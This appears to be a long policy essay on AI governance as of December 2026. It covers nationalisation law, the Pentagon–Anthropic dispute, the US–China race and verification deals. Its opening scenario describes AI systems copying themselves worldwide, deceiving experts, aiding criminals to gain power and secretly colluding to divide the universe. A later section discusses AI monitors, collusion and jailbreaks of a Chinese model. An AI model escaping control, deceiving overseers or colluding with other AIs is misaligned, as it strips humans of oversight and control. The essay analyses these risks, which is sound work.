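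By then Agent-4 has copied itself to computers around the world. It publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen begin using it, and many countries put it in charge of targeting weapons.

After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner propose a deal to Elara-3 because they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. The deal leaves Earth to Elara-3 and the people it serves. The Chinese AI gets half of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps a quarter for the United States and its allies. The three then design another AI to enforce a public arms control treaty, and secretly build their own deal into it. Humanity survives and prospers but permanently loses three quarters of space.

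Competition both helps and hurts in this story. With more companies, it was more likely that at least one would build a trustworthy AI, and the hospital deaths made the public and government act sooner. But it was also more likely that at least one would build a dangerous one, and the race made every company reluctant to slow down. The author is unsure whether more variety among AI systems is good or bad overall.

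The scenario shows how such a contest could unfold, but it offers little evidence of how likely any step is. Kokotajlo, who helped shape it, found the sequence of crisis and treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. The author tried endings without the treaty-enforcing AI and couldn't make them work, but admits that may have been due to a lack of imagination. The American companies also merge partway through the story, so it can't show whether competition among them would have stayed stable.

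### Whether rival AI systems can check one another

Supporters of having several developers hope that one company's AI would notice if another's misbehaved. Forethought suggests using systems from different companies to monitor each other where the stakes are high, such as in the armed forces. This could work, but only under certain conditions.

The systems have to be about equally capable. In the scenario, Elara-3 was right about Agent-4 but couldn't prove it to human experts because Agent-4 was better at deceiving them. Real leads are short now, but if AI research speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger gap in ability. At the pace Epoch AI measured, a month's lead amounts to about 1.2 points on its index. If progress became ten times faster, a month's lead would amount to about 12 points. To limit the gap, Forethought suggests making the leader sell its rivals models trained with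 a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power takes into account better algorithms as well as chips.

Defence also has to keep up with attack. If a defending AI stops 99% of attacks and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. An attacking AI may also have more options, because it doesn't have to ask permission or obey the law as a well-behaved AI does. Agent-4, for example, helped criminals so that frightened governments would give it more power. Forethought therefore wants the people who secure critical systems to get powerful new hacking tools before anyone else.

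Finally, the AI systems must not collude. The AI Futures Project points out that AI systems may gain more from a deal to share the gains than from policing each other, if each can trust the others to keep it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can work together against their instructions without anyone planning it. But those agents all came from OpenAI, so the attack is only weak evidence that rival developers' systems would cooperate.

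Separate suppliers aren't always independent. If three drone makers all use the same company's AI to design their software, a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to all three makers' drones. Forethought therefore recommends that the AI used to design weapons also come from several developers. A single project could train several different models to monitor one another, but whoever runs the project could instruct all of them to ignore a problem.

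### Losing control without a single failure

Even good checks between AI systems wouldn't prevent a danger that can arise when every system does what its user asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers, and people would have less money to spend.

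Competition could reduce human control over important decisions without anyone choosing that outcome. Suppose two firms start out equal in size. One has people review its important decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other leaves them to AI and grows by 15%. After twenty years, the first firm has only 29% of their combined business. People now review a much smaller share of the important decisions, even though neither firm has changed its policy and no AI has disobeyed.

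Governments face similar pressure from rival states. A government that raises most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as in some oil-rich states that depend little on their taxpayers. It could also use AI in place of police and soldiers who might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to repair another can make matters worse. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they keep an income but come to rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes or labour.

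This is a good argument against relying on competition, but it doesn't do much to support a merger. A single developer would still sell AI to competing firms, and its government would still have foreign rivals. Merging the developers would also put control of AI in fewer hands while ordinary people were losing other kinds of influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that could slow it, such as public anger or organised opposition. Following the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Lawsuits and state laws against AI companies show that some people are already resisting.

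The objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and workers whom AI can replace gain little by going on strike. Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict. Governments could at least look for early signs of the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make.

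### Accidents against seizures of power

People who agree on all these mechanisms can still disagree about whether to merge the developers if they differ on how likely accidents are compared with seizures of power. According to Frazier, the Biden administration allegedly considered keeping the number of frontier companies fairly low. He thinks fear of accidents and stolen models probably explains this. Forethought leans against merging the developers, partly because it puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many researchers do.

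A rough calculation shows how much this estimate matters. Suppose merging the developers removes a third of the risk of a catastrophic accident but raises the chance that someone seizes power from 2% to 8%. If a seizure matters only when no accident has happened, these are the chances of avoiding both:

| Accident risk with several developers | Several developers | One project |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 89% | 86% |
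| 30% | 69% | 74% |
| 60% | 39% | 55% |

With these numbers, a merger is better only if the accident risk before it is above about 16%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put that risk far higher, but they would expect failure with either one project or several. If a lasting dictatorship is half as bad as human extinction, the threshold falls to about 9%, close to the upper end of Forethought's range.

The result depends just as much on how much accident risk a merger would remove. If it removed only a tenth of that risk, the risk would have to exceed about 39% before merging made sense. Forethought expects the reduction to be small, because regulation could slow several companies too and an American merger might lead China to speed up. It says it would reconsider if regulation turned out to be very unlikely to restrain the companies, or if someone designed a central project that reliably shared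 its AI and prevented coups.

The two dangers also overlap. A leader might attempt a coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and then lose power to it. Work on detecting hidden goals in AI would therefore make both accidents and coups less likely, however many developers there are. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between one project and several. Both arrangements depend heavily on the US government, which would have to run a single project well or regulate several.

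## Whether the US government could take control and run AI development well

A US president can badly damage an AI company but has much less power to take one over. Running the company well afterwards would be even harder, because the people who know how to build its models could leave.

### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act is the best-known option. Under its first title, the president can require businesses to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work, and can allocate scarce materials, as Schadlow explains in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. "National defense" has a broad meaning here. The Mercatus Center quotes a definition that takes in energy production, homeland security and "any directly related activity". In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act to make developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo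 Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

A president could probably use the Defense Production Act to move a Pentagon order for computing power ahead of a bank's. It is much less certain that the president could use it to change the terms on which a company sells its model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. Requiring a company to hand over an existing model looks more like an ordinary order than requiring it to train a new one that refuses fewer requests. Precedents are scarce because, according to the law firm Jones Walker, the Act's allocation power has been little tested since the Korean War.

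The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president seize property under certain conditions, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A provision of the 1948 military draft law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, though that provision would be hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model.

The Supreme Court set the main limit on presidential seizures in 1952. During the Korean War, with a strike about to stop production, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Court ruled against Truman by six to three. It held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and that Truman had it from neither. Five years earlier, Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize factories in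 labour disputes. A president who took over Anthropic by executive order would face the same objection, and the steel case suggests that even a war might not overcome it.

Even a lawful seizure would be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay owners a fair price, so Ackerman's proposal to pay them nothing would probably fail in court. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026, about an eighth of annual federal spending. Buying shares on the market would avoid the legal fight but might not give the government control. At Anthropic, for example, the founders could still outvote a government that had bought every share available to the public.

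Export and security powers are a faster way to stop a company from selling a model, but the government can't use them to make a company build one. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send advanced technology abroad, and can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, after Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited. According to the Cairo Review, White House officials, intelligence agencies and companies improvised the decision, and it remains unclear who has the authority to restrict a model.

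Congress could authorise a takeover. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in 1917 under a wartime power that Congress had already given the president, and Congress then guaranteed the owners an income. In 1946 it gave the government ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. A recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, according to the Cairo Review. An act of Congress would supply the authority Truman lacked, but the government would still have to pay the owners and respect their rights to free speech and due process.

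### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test of these powers so far began with a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in July 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. But Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits through software or see directly how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

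In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but dropped most of the others. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

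Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the armed forces and the second that they needed it.

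Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Justice Department later took the narrower position in court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

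Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The Pentagon cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change the model, and an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

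Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In Washington, the federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
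|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can count as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product, whatever their motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond |
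| Outcome | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won |

The courts disagreed about the designations partly because the two laws define a risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but the two courts did disagree about motive.

Lin had strong evidence of retaliation. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. By the time of the ruling, the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had shown that it couldn't change a deployed copy.

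The appeals court focused on future models, which the Pentagon would need and Anthropic would decide how to train. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar point about the California decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He says Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allowed, but a weaker reason to put an American company in the same legal category as a saboteur.

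Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the appeals ruling, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still going in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

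### How much leverage the government had

The government could threaten a large part of Anthropic's business without owning a share of the company. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. Anthropic told the California court that if the government's measures stood, it could lose at least half its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026.

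Yet the Pentagon didn't get the contract term it wanted, despite the pressure. Anthropic kept both limits and went to court. OpenAI, however, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Much of the officials' leverage therefore came from competition, because they could punish one developer and buy from another. If the government had merged the companies beforehand, it would have had no other supplier, though it could have replaced the managers.

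The steel case was of limited help to Anthropic because a president has much more freedom to direct what agencies buy than to seize companies' property. Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that claim because Anthropic hadn't shown that the president clearly lacked such power, but she ruled against the ban on other grounds.

The dispute also makes it less clear that government control would make AI safer, since the company wanted limits on its model and the government wanted them removed. Some people will think the Pentagon was right, because elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Whoever was right, a government could use the same powers to make AI development more cautious or less.

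### Staff, knowledge and contracts

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard sets aside the legal problems by assuming that a determined government will find a way to take control. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, thinks coercion could destroy what officials wanted to control.

A government that took over a frontier AI laboratory would depend on its researchers, because the work has no settled recipe as steelmaking does. Researchers guess which experiments will still work on a larger scale, and much of what they know isn't written down. They can also leave easily, because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements and many of the most important researchers are already rich. Paying the owners a fair price could encourage departures, since researchers who hold shares would receive their money at once and have less reason to stay.

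In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, the government first demands access to an existing model, then to the newest one. The newest model has learned during training to refuse some military tasks, so officials order the company to retrain it. Staff comply but stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. Investors become alarmed, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has promised to buy, which can cost tens of billions of dollars. The government rescues the company in return for board seats, but by then it is no longer at the frontier.

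A modest slowdown would be enough for that. If the best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and a takeover slows one company by a third, that company will be almost five points behind after a year. That is about the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record.

The real dispute has not followed this scenario. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight months after its designation. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, because the California court had protected Anthropic for most of that time and nobody had forced it to retrain a model. The essay's example of Meta is also out of date. jhallard writes that Meta hired leading researchers at enormous cost and still failed to rejoin the top laboratories, but Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, came within seven points of the leaders on Epoch AI's index, or about half a year of progress. With enough money, an organisation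 can build a good part of what it lacks, although a federal agency would find it hard to match Meta's salaries.

jhallard counts lost speed as a failure. A government that took over the companies in order to slow them down might accept that loss, or even welcome it. The departure of alignment researchers would still be a serious problem. The state would own dangerous models after losing some of the people best able to make them safe, and if it had taken over only one company, its former staff could go on racing at the others.

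Staff may not keep this power for long. As AI automates research, a company that once depended on 200 irreplaceable people might depend on 15 executives, and the government knows how to put pressure on executives. jhallard therefore thinks the government may do best to wait. But a company with so few staff would be easier to misuse.

The Cairo Review also predicts that soft nationalisation will come before any formal takeover, partly because frontier developers have contracts for cloud computing, chips and energy, and run products that other businesses depend on. A takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and competition law all at once. Officials might go further in response to developments such as a leap in dangerous capabilities, a major training run they learned about too late, military dependence on a model, or a foreign breakthrough.

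### Two government projects

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence that the American state can run a difficult technical project. The Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb less than three years later. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people. But contractors did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which weakens the argument that government control would keep AI models out of foreign hands.

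NASA's Space Launch System is evidence that the government might not run AI development well. In 2010 Congress told NASA to build a giant rocket by the end of 2016 and, where practicable, to keep using contractors from the Space Shuttle. The rocket first flew in November 2022. NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four missions would cost $4.1 billion to launch, including the crew capsule and ground systems. SpaceX developed a less powerful rocket, the Falcon Heavy, with its own money. It first flew in 2018 and cost customers roughly $100 million a launch.

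SpaceX owed much of its early growth to NASA, which paid it to carry cargo to the space station. NASA did better as a demanding customer than as the manager of a rocket that Congress had partly designed to protect jobs. A state AI project can succeed if it has a clear goal and can hire the best people, but politics can easily take away both.

A frontier AI project would differ from the Manhattan Project in at least three ways:

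- **Cost.** The bomb cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Buying OpenAI alone at its March valuation would cost about 24 times as much, before the government paid for a single new chip.
- **Ownership.** In 1942 no company had an atomic bomb business to protect. Today investors own the developers, and Google's laboratory is part of a much larger company.
- **Civilian use.** Nobody depended on atomic bombs to write software or answer customers. A state that moved chips from public services to secret research would interrupt work across the economy, and voters would notice.

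Scientists in 1942 had a strong reason to accept secrecy and modest pay, because they feared Hitler would get the atomic bomb first. Many AI researchers now worry about what their own government would do with AI.

### What Washington has in December 2026

The federal government's main testing body is CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department. OpenAI wants it to evaluate models before release. Developers work with it voluntarily. According to the Cairo Review, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in allowing evaluations, but soon took the page down. The executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day period in which agencies can use classified tests to examine a model before release. The order rejected any requirement for a licence or official approval.

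Intelligence agencies have more practical experience. The National Security Agency uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, according to press reports, and Anthropic has placed some of its engineers there. This gives the government skilled users of frontier AI, but some of the expertise is that of Anthropic's employees.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). He said it would consult consumers, religious groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has since obtained deadlines for the companies' voluntary safety accord. It can bring officials and executives together, but it has no laboratory of its own.

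President Trump hasn't asked for much more. In November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The government can restrict a model within days, but it has no organisation that could run a frontier developer. Even a good licensing system would need staff that the government hasn't hired.

### Distrust of the government in office

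Many people who want the state to control AI don't want this administration to do it. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress didn't pass the Defense Production Act so that Trump and Hegseth could "extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Mike Masnick of Techdirt sees Trump's interest in AI shares as a demand for "a cut to avoid attacking these companies". On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes state ownership no matter who proposes it. The California ruling gives all three some support, since a federal judge found that officials had used security powers to punish a critic.

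How much this should count against a new law depends on when the danger will come. If Congress created a power in January 2027, Trump would hold it for two years. If the law lasted twenty years and the danger were spread evenly, a tenth of the danger would fall in those two years, and the character of later governments would matter far more. If recursive self-improvement put half the danger into those two years, Trump's judgement would matter as much as that of all his successors over the remaining eighteen. People who expect very fast progress therefore have the strongest reason both to want government action soon and to care who is in office.

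Without new laws, the government could still do harm. It restricted Fable 5 and designated Anthropic without any AI safety statute. A new law could limit the government's discretion with safeguards like those Anthropic suggests, such as making officials persuade a judge before they block a model. These safeguards would depend on courts being willing to enforce them. Anthropic won protection in one court within 17 days, but more than eight months after suing, it was still fighting the designation in the other.

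Some kinds of government involvement require little trust in the president. Victims can sue a developer without the administration's help, and the public can read test results that a law requires companies to publish. A power to stop releases requires more trust, although independent evaluators and judges can check how officials use it. Public ownership requires the most, because the president would normally choose the people in charge, and they could change a model's safeguards without first proving that the company had done something wrong.

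## Whether restraint at home hands the lead to China

An American law can't slow down a Chinese company. Opponents of almost every kind of government involvement therefore object that if American developers hold back, Chinese ones will overtake them.

The argument is strongest if very advanced AI would let one state overpower all the others. A country that came second by a few months might then never catch up. An American slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead would let an authoritarian state build dangerous AI first, out of reach of American courts, voters and auditors, and Americans would still be exposed to any accident.

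A model from the Chinese company Zhipu already lends this worry some support. GLM-5.3, released in the summer of 2026, can build working cyberattacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test.

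### How far behind China is

The best Chinese model was about three months behind in early December, by the most recent general measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the leading open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a long-run index from Artificial Analysis, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader by then was Fable 5.2, at 368.

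In cybersecurity the gap is about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

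The choice of test explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests probably understate how far behind the open models are. Results vary even within cybersecurity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on one benchmark, CyberGym, but did worse than Western models on others.

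The size of the gap also depends on the date used to measure it. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. Counting from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi, gives 52 days. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi started in second place on a different Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Fable 5.1. Epoch AI put the average gap for open models at four months in the first part of 2026.

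All these figures compare released models. OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger models that they haven't released, so their actual lead may be longer, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Three to seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the lead, but a government shouldn't base a law on the exact number.

### What chip controls do to the gap

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. About 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

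A sevenfold advantage in chips has given the United States a lead of only a few months, partly because following is easier than leading. Chinese developers can read published research and train their models on American models' answers, a method called distillation. They also rent chips in other countries, which the 10% figure excludes.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips.

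If that is right, the effect on the gap could be large. Suppose a new Moonshot model is two months behind the frontier at release, and the frontier keeps moving. Just before the next release, the gap would be eight months if Moonshot releases a model every six months, and fourteen if it releases one a year. Other Chinese developers would release models during some of that time, though they would be short of chips too.

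Chips also matter after training. If two countries have equally good models but one can run seven times as many copies, that country is stronger, especially once the copies do AI research. So benchmark scores probably understate the American advantage. But the export controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chips and may make it less willing to negotiate. As of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

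### Two countries choosing how fast to go

Even a country with a comfortable lead may not want to use it to improve safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries. Without knowing the other's choice, each chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that puts less priority on reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff *A*. The other can still adopt the technology later and gets *B*. AGI developed under the accelerated strategy is riskier.

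A simplified version with invented numbers shows when restraint can last. Let *A* be 100 and *B* be 40. Each country has an even chance of being first if both go at the same speed, but a country that accelerates alone is always first. Accelerated AGI does both countries an expected harm of *C*, whoever builds it.

| | *C* is 20 | *C* is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates alone | 80 for that country, 20 for the other | 50 for that country, −10 for the other |
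| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

When *C* is 20, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 50 each when they could have had 70. When *C* is 50, a country that races alone drops from 70 to 50, so mutual restraint is stable. But a country that expects the other to race will still race too, because it gets 20 by racing and −10 by holding back. Mutual restraint becomes stable at a *C* of 30, which is half the difference between *A* and *B*.

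Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation is more stable.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that both countries see the danger in the same way. If the United States thinks *C* is 50 and China thinks it is 20, China will accelerate whether or not the United States does, and the United States, knowing this, will accelerate too. Convincing only American officials of the danger therefore achieves little in this model. The United States can also gain by showing China its evidence that advanced AI is hard to control, though governments rarely share national security research with rivals.

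Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, is more pessimistic. In his basic game between the United States and China, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding decisive new weapons or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest worse. Letting the countries play repeatedly also makes it worse, even though repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Cooperation to limit the spread of AI becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

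In both papers, restraint between states is possible because they share the danger. In Tan's model of companies, shared danger made no difference because the rival would deploy anyway.

### Why racing might not serve the country that wins

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country shouldn't race even for selfish reasons. They begin by granting much of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI could come soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. They then list five catastrophes that could follow:

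- misaligned AI takes control;
- people use obedient AI to seize power;
- a rival starts a war to stop the leader from getting there;
- a series of disruptions adds up until society can't recover;
- people gradually hand so much over to AI that they lose control without any single failure.

These five risks depend on different assumptions, so a reader who dismisses one still has to address the others. If each had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 14%. If racing doubled each to 6%, the total would be nearly 27%, and the winner of the race would face most of that risk as well as the loser.

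Preventive war is the danger that supporters of racing most often leave out. The more decisive they expect AGI to be, the more reason a losing country has to attack before the winner gets it. If the case for racing depends on the winner gaining total victory, then the same assumption makes racing more dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. In the example above, a smaller advantage from coming first makes restraint much easier. If the country that came second got 80 instead of 40, the danger would have to exceed only 10, rather than 30, for mutual restraint to be stable.

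They accept that racing may make sense if the rival is certain to race, but think it is a mistake to assume so. In the example with *C* at 50, holding back is better if the chance that the rival races is below 40%. A country's own choice also affects that chance. Suppose China would race with probability 50% if the United States held back and 90% if the United States raced. Holding back would then be worth 30 on average, and racing 23.

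In a follow-up paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead, and two countries could go to war, each expecting to win.

The case against racing is a persuasive reply to people who treat the race as an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it is less reassuring about China itself. Moonshot and Zhipu keep releasing models close to the frontier whatever the Chinese government intends. Even if that government isn't racing now, it could start within months, with capable companies ready to help.

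### Plan A: a deal that each side can check

The most detailed proposal for escaping the race is "Plan A", a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, said development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

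The two countries first declare their computing power and pause training, as a reader's guide called *Executive summary* explains. Training then resumes under four principles, which Daniel Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours:

1. **Buy time.** The deal bans rapid, automated cycles of AI building better AI.
2. **Publish the research.** Companies make public how they train models and what their research data centres are doing. Customers' conversations stay private.
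3. **Spread AI widely.** Companies in several countries catch up with the frontier, so that nobody has an overwhelming lead.
4. **Keep it reversible.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since signing it.

Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator above them. Other countries that have large AI projects or help make chips would join later.

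Inspectors would have to confirm what declared data centres are doing and make sure there are no undeclared ones. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Verification devices would cost billions of dollars at first, then add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. The technology isn't ready, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special hardware.

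A secret project with the missing 1% of the world's chips couldn't win an open race. But if the deal limited everyone else to using 5% of their chips to make AI more capable, the project would have a fifth as much computing power for this as the rest of the world combined. It could also read all the published research. Stricter limits would let a cheat compete with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to get better at finding hidden chips as the limits tightened.

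A more serious danger is that the deal collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that chips would pile up during the slowdown, so a race that restarted would be much faster than one that had never stopped. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If that continued for five years, the world would be adding about a hundred times as much capacity as it does now. This hardly matters if the present race is almost certain to end in disaster, but if the risk is 10% and a shortage of chips would keep progress gradual, a failed deal could be much worse than none.

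The fourth principle is meant to solve this problem. Each side would either hold a switch that could disable the other's new data centres or build its own in a third country, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. American data centres would go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country seems likely to agree to this today. Even if they did, the threat might become harder to carry out once the plan was working, because in the scenario only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s and AI does most of the remaining work. Destroying the data centres would then stop much of the economy, so a leader might hesitate even after clear cheating, and a false alarm would be a disaster.

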